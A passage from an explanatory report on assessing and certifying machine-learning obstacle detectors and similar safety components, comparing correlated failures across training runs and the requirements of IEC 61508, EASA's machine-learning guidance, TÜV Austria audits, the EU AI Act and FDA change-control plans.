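Kirsch and Gal (2022), in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"*, object that the label-free estimate is circular. Jiang and colleagues prove that the average error and disagreement rates differ by no more than the calibration error, a measure of how far the procedure is from being calibrated. But measuring the calibration error requires labels, and anyone who has labels can count the wrong answers directly. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge this, though they think calibration may be a safe assumption for data like the training data.

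An assessor without labels therefore has to assume that calibration carries over to the new conditions. Kirsch and Gal tested this assumption with 25 networks trained on CIFAR-10. They compared the CIFAR-10 test images with CINIC-10, which adds downsized ImageNet photographs of the same ten classes. Calibration was clearly worse on CINIC-10. On both sets, it also got worse as the researchers included images on which the networks disagreed more. The estimate is therefore least reliable in the situations where a railway would most want it, such as the first winter on a new line.

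Disagreement can still serve as a warning, because in the same experiment the error rate rose almost in a straight line with the disagreement rate. Jiang and colleagues also tested networks on photographs, art, cartoons and sketches, and found the two rates roughly equal for many combinations of training and test style. Pretrained networks had three exceptions, one of which was training on photographs and testing on sketches.

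Comparing copies can reveal a new problem only if they do not all share it. The two runs of the reflective-vest detector gave different answers for a trespasser without a vest, so comparing them would expose the fault. If both had relied on the vest, both would have classified the track as clear.

### Seeds, data, designs and sensors

The table compares pairs of programs with pairs of networks. Its joint failure rates are derived from the published failure counts, the variation between runs and the disagreement rates.

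| Pair | One fails | Both fail | Both would fail if independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programs by different students (Knight and Leveson) | 0.07% | 0.0013% | 0.00004% |
| Networks with different seeds (Jordan) | 5.6% | 3.5% | 0.3% |
| Networks with different starting weights (Jiang and colleagues) | 33.7% | at least 18% | 11% |
| Networks with different starting weights and data (Jiang and colleagues) | 33.6% | at least 16% | 11% |

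The last two rows give only minimums because, with ten classes, two networks can both be wrong and still disagree. Networks from the same procedure have nearly half or more of their errors in common, whether or not they share the seed's random choices. The student programs differed far more, but their task and failure rates were also very different from the networks'.

There is a mathematical reason to prefer separate data. Let r_S(x) be the share of runs on the data set S that fail on x. Two copies trained on the same data set both fail on x with an average probability of

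r(x)² + variance of r_S(x) between data sets

and collecting separate data for each copy removes the second term. This assumes that each copy still gets the same amount of data. If the developers instead divide one collection, each copy learns from fewer images. When Jordan removed 80% of the training images, even a large ensemble of the resulting networks reached only 89.8% accuracy, compared with 94.4% for a typical single network trained on all of them.

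For language models, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, found that an ensemble can outperform one larger model when training text is scarce. With 200 million tokens (words or parts of words), they estimate that a single model's loss cannot fall below 3.43 at any size. Combining many 300-million-parameter models lowers the loss towards 3.34. Varying only the starting weights or only the data order gives most of this benefit. However, a lower average loss does not show that the models fail on different inputs, and the refusal experiments by Chang and colleagues found that models from separate pretraining runs share many weak points.

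Identical copies can also receive different inputs, for example from two cameras. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini cite an experiment that took inputs on which the Knight and Leveson programs had failed and reran the programs with slightly altered data. The retry failed between 0% and 99% of the time, depending on the fault. Similarly, two cameras side by side could help when a reflection affects only one of them, but would do little for a posture the network has never learned to recognise.

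In *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection*, Nagao and Machida (2026) compared combinations of different detection models and different cameras in a driving simulator. They counted shared errors object by object, since an image can contain several objects. If two detectors both find a person, only one finds a bicycle and neither finds a dog, then at least one detector is right for two-thirds of the objects, and both are right for one-third. These are the upper and lower limits on the share of objects that any voting rule can get right. The upper limit holds because no vote can recover an object that every detector misses. A developer can calculate both limits before choosing a rule, but needs labelled objects to do so.

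Sensors that work on different physical principles are more likely to have a low covariance, since darkness affects a camera but not a lidar's laser pulses, but this advantage still needs measuring. *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help to Test for Super-Human Automated Driving Performance?* (2021) concludes from preliminary results that neural networks cannot be assumed to be independent, even if they use different sources of data. It adds that its findings do not directly apply to combinations as different as camera, lidar and radar.

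The hazard rate that Peleska and colleagues calculated for driverless freight trains depends on the three camera units failing independently. If dense fog blinds all three, the system's failure rate cannot be lower than the rate at which obstacles appear in such fog, however reliable each unit is in clear weather.

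## What standards and assessors ask for

Assessors work mainly from published standards, many of which predate the use of learned systems in safety functions. Newer documents cover training but differ on how much of the evidence must be numerical. None of those described here specifies how many training runs a developer must show.

### IEC 61508 and its next edition

The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 barely covers artificial intelligence. One of its tables of software techniques advises against using AI to correct faults. Morikawa and Matsubara interpret this restrictively in *Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components* (2020), and believe that the standard does not allow software with an explicit probability of failing its safety requirements. The table entry only weakly supports excluding learned components in general, because it concerns systems that reconfigure themselves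 while running, which a frozen obstacle detector does not do. The point about probability is stronger, but the limits in the SIL table apply to the whole safety function, and for software the standard prescribes techniques instead of a failure rate. Probabilistic testing is one of these techniques, and the standard only recommends it.

Morikawa and Matsubara discuss several ways around the difficulty. The most established is to add a conventional monitor that stops the machine when the learned component's output looks dangerous, so that only the monitor has to meet the safety integrity level (SIL). This is hard for an obstacle detector, because a monitor that could recognise a person the detector missed would make the detector unnecessary.

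They also borrow a numerical criterion from IEC TS 62998-1, a specification for sensors that protect people:

probability of an acceptable output > 1 − L/D

The required probability is 1 − L/D, where L is the highest permitted rate of dangerous failures per hour and D is the number of demands per hour. At four demands an hour, SIL 3 requires a probability of 1 − 2.5 × 10⁻⁸. Showing this by direct testing with 95% frequentist confidence would take about 120 million failure-free demands. Morikawa and Matsubara's example instead assumes normally distributed outputs, so its result depends on the tail more than five standard deviations from the mean.

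A proven-in-use claim costs less, but it requires exactly the same program and processor throughout a long operating record, so the first retraining invalidates it. Some argue that developers must also revalidate the whole system after any retraining, because nobody can trace which behaviour a change in the weights affects.

A third edition is close to publication. Voting on Part 1, whose scope now covers AI, closes on 13 November 2026 (IEC, 2026). The new edition uses the three technology classes explained in ISO/IEC TR 5469, a 2024 technical report. Engineers can develop class I software under existing functional-safety standards. For class II, those standards are not enough, but engineers can identify additional methods that provide the necessary properties. For class III, they know of no sufficient set of methods.

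BSI, the British standards body, published the draft scope of Part 1 of *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* for comment. It includes class II only in combination with ISO/IEC TS 22440, the successor to the technical report. According to BSI, the draft scope of Part 3, on software, also names class III but does not state the same condition. A developer of a deep neural network would therefore have to look mainly to TS 22440 for requirements on training. According to ISO/IEC records, that specification was still incomplete in April 2026, when the comment period closed on its third part, a committee draft with examples.

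According to IEC, the new edition also revises the annex on "proven in use", with new wording, explanations and examples. This could help clarify how many operating hours are required, since published tables differ by a factor of ten.

ISO published ISO/PAS 8800, a specification for road vehicles, in 2024. *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026) places it among the emerging standards that extend safety assurance to AI. The specification covers inadequate outputs as well as systematic errors and random hardware faults, so a car that overlooks a pedestrian has a safety problem even if its code and hardware have no faults.

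### Stability of the training and stability of the model

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) gives the most detailed guidance on training. Issue 02 of its concept paper on machine learning (March 2024) sets objectives for companies seeking approval for a learned system. EASA calls these a first set of usable objectives, not definitive guidance. It does not accept systems that continue to learn in service.

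Under EASA's Objective LM-11, the applicant should analyse the stability of the learning algorithm, meaning how much the result of training changes when its inputs change. The analysis should cover fluctuations in the training data, such as replaced examples, added noise and wrong labels. The applicant may also consider random starting weights, the optimisation method and the tuning of settings.

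Objective LM-12 concerns the stability of the trained model. The applicant keeps the weights fixed and examines how the output responds to disturbances in operation, such as sensor noise. The tests must cover all the conditions for which the applicant designed the system, including rare and extreme ones.

For the obstacle detector, LM-11 would mean training it several times and comparing the resulting models. LM-12 would mean adding noise to the images given to one frozen model. A model can pass the noise test easily even if another training run would have produced a much worse model. It is also possible that every run produces nearly the same model, but that this model stops detecting a person as soon as the image becomes slightly grainy.

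Of the rules described here, LM-11 comes closest to requiring a measurement of between-run variance. But it does not set a number of runs, and under objective LM-02 the applicant chooses the stability metrics and their acceptable levels. An applicant could train five models, report that their accuracy is almost equal, and never find out whether they miss different obstacles.

Under Objective LM-07, EASA asks for evidence that the training process is reproducible. It uses "reproducible" in a statistical sense, meaning that the type of model should be flexible enough to fit the task but not so flexible that its results depend heavily on the sample. The methods it suggests, such as cross-validation and bootstrapping, involve training several models.

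The guidance on the related objective LM-08 is less helpful. It measures variance as the variance of the error on the training data, without specifying whether to calculate this over examples or over runs. If an applicant calculates it over examples and each answer is either right or wrong, an average error of a gives a variance of a(1 − a), regardless of the results other runs would have given.

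### A bound that large networks rarely meet

EASA also wants a number. Objective LM-04 requires quantifiable generalisation bounds. One in the concept paper limits the gap between the error rates in training and in use by means of the VC dimension d, a measure of how flexible a type of model is. With n training examples and probability 1 − δ,

gap < √([d × ln(2n/d) + ln(1/δ)] / n)

With a VC dimension of one million and one million training images, the formula permits a gap of 83 percentage points. Reducing the gap to one point would take about 124 billion images. EASA acknowledges that such bounds are often too loose for neural networks unless the amount of training data is unreasonably large. For now it suggests computing bounds from a large separate test set, which again means testing the finished model.

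That test set must share no data points with the training data. EASA also warns that if the applicant changes the data or settings after a disappointing test, the test set may no longer be valid and the applicant may need a new one. This addresses part of the problem of repeated attempts, but EASA sets no stricter threshold for an applicant who has already failed several times.

### Reproducing the model and moving it to an aircraft

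Under objective CM-01, applicants must apply configuration management, including version control, archiving and reproducibility, to everything they produce in development. The guidance names the data sets used to develop the frozen model and the tools that transformed the data. It does not mention models that developers trained and rejected.

Developers usually train a model on large computers and then convert it to run on a smaller one in the aircraft. EASA calls the converted version the inference model. Objective IMP-07 requires the applicant to identify differences between the training platform and the platform used to verify the inference model, for example in their mathematical libraries, and to assess their effect. This objective does not apply if the applicant verifies all the model's properties on the type of computer used in the aircraft. Objective IMP-09 requires the applicant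 to repeat the stability tests of LM-12 on the inference model, since conversion could have made it more sensitive to noise.

EASA lists which objectives apply again after a change. A new version of the training software reopens all the learning objectives from LM-01 to LM-15, even if the data and the task stay the same. This is sensible because the same seed can produce a different model with the new version. Moving an unchanged model to a new onboard computer reopens the implementation objectives, but not the analysis of training stability. To use an approved model at another airport, the applicant must repeat the performance test and the stability analyses.

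EASA has begun to turn this guidance into rules, using Issue 02 as the basis. On 10 November 2025 it published a first proposal, NPA 2025-07, with detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation (EASA, 2026). A second proposal, planned for 2026, was to fit the general framework into the regulations for each branch of aviation, according to *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation* (Bailey, 2025).

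In June 2026 the agency also released a proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper for comment. It adds reinforcement learning and advanced automation, in which the human may be remote or absent (EASA, 2026). Issue 02 covers only systems that assist people or work with them, so Issue 03 fits a driverless train better.

### A statistical test as the core of an audit

The Austrian certification company TÜV Austria starts from the finished model. Schweighofer, Brune and colleagues (2025), in *Safe and Certifiable AI Systems*, describe its audit catalogue, in development since 2019, which auditors have already applied to AI systems in production. The core of an audit has three requirements:

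- a precise statistical definition of the application domain
- minimum performance requirements that depend on the risk
- a statistical test of these requirements on independent samples from the domain

For the obstacle detector, these would be the operational profile, the 1% target and a test such as 299 obstacles without a miss. The test concerns p(h), so the developer can pass it without showing other runs. The auditors also assess the team's competence, data collection, the modelling process and monitoring in service. Schweighofer and colleagues report that audits have repeatedly found test data that leaked into training, poorly defined domains, neglected biases and missing controls for changes in the data.

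### Changing a model after approval

The EU AI Act, in force since August 2024, requires the provider of a high-risk system to test it against metrics and probabilistic thresholds set in advance. After a substantial modification, the provider must have the system's conformity assessed again. A modification is substantial if the original assessment did not foresee it and it affects compliance with the Act's requirements or changes the system's purpose. For systems that continue to learn in service, changes that the provider determined in advance and documented for the first assessment are not substantial modifications.

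These provisions apply to trains and aircraft only indirectly. The European Commission must take the Act's technical requirements into account when it makes rules for those sectors, and EASA presents its 2025 proposal as a response to those requirements.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a similar arrangement for medical devices. A manufacturer can submit a predetermined change control plan, which describes the intended changes, the protocol for making and testing them, and their risks and benefits. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can release a retrained model without a new application if the model meets the agreed criteria.

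Such a plan has to allow for the number of updates. Suppose a railway had a similar plan for monthly retraining, and each new detector had to find 299 obstacles without a miss. If every new model's miss rate were just over the 1% limit, there would be a 46% chance that at least one of the year's 12 models passed. Requiring each model to find 546 obstacles without a miss would keep this chance below 5%.

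### The rules side by side

| Rules | Numerical failure bound? | Several runs? | Discarded runs disclosed? | What triggers retesting? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IEC 61508 (2010) | For the safety function, but not for its software | No | No | Any software change, as far as an impact analysis shows |
| EASA, Issue 02 | Yes, a generalisation bound, with no fixed value | Implied by the stability analysis, with no minimum number | Not explicitly | A new site, task, training software or onboard computer |
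| TÜV Austria (Schweighofer and colleagues) | Minimum performance, depending on risk | Not for the statistical test | Not for the statistical test | Rules for updates still developing |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Thresholds appropriate to the purpose | No | Not explicitly, but the documentation must include all test reports | A substantial modification |
| FDA change control plan | Acceptance criteria for each planned change | No | Not explicitly | Each planned change; significant changes outside the plan need a new application |

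The column on discarded runs has the largest gap. A developer could train 100 models, test them all on the same images and submit the best one, and in most of these systems no explicit rule would require the developer to mention the other 99. The AI Act's requirement to provide all test reports might reveal them, if the developer counts those comparisons as tests.

### Evidence from numbers and evidence from process

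Durand, Dubois and Moss (2023) argue in *Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems* that the finished model should be certified as a black box, by its probability of failure. They observe that many different models could come from the same data, so an assessor mainly needs the model itself and a test set that its developers have never seen. They recommend keeping records of seeds and training data, but consider these records less critical for certification.

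Durand and colleagues use the example of a camera system that finds the runway during landing and may fail on at most one approach in 10,000. The test set holds 3,488 images from nine flights. Even if the images were all independent and the system made no mistakes, they would support an upper limit on the failure probability no lower than about 9 in 10,000. Durand and colleagues therefore estimate the probability with an algorithm that picks simulated conditions near the boundary between success and failure. They stop the algorithm early, as an illustration, and obtain an estimate of 58 failures in 10,000. They suggest restricting the system to the last two nautical miles or improving the model, and repeating the process until performance is satisfactory.

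The training records matter more in that last step than the black-box argument implies, because that step involves repeated attempts on the same test data. Durand and colleagues keep the failed test images from the developers but let them learn the general characteristics of the failures, which can still influence the next model.

Khlaaf takes the opposite position in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2023). Khlaaf argues that software failures are systematic, so measuring them with methods made for random hardware failures is technically infeasible and does not help to uncover the design problems that cause them. Measurement is infeasible for the strictest limits, such as the 10⁻⁹ failures per hour that Butler and Finelli examined, but not for a detector with a target of 1%. The objection that measurement does not uncover design problems applies at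 any target. If a detector finds 299 track workers in reflective vests, for example, we cannot tell from the count that it relies on the vests. Khlaaf would first define the conditions in which the system may operate and then look for hazards in the whole system, including those that arise when it works as intended.

Morikawa and Matsubara point out that a learned component can give wrong outputs even if its developers followed a reliable process throughout, so process evidence has a gap too. In the lottery, good and bad detectors could come with the same data checks, reviews and version records. Inspecting the process does not produce a limit on the failure rate, although EASA is right that a model's behaviour "cannot be separated from the data and learning process".

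An auditor can check whether a limit derived from testing is valid by examining how the developers divided the data. This can reveal leaks, like those found in TÜV Austria's audits, that a count of successes does not.
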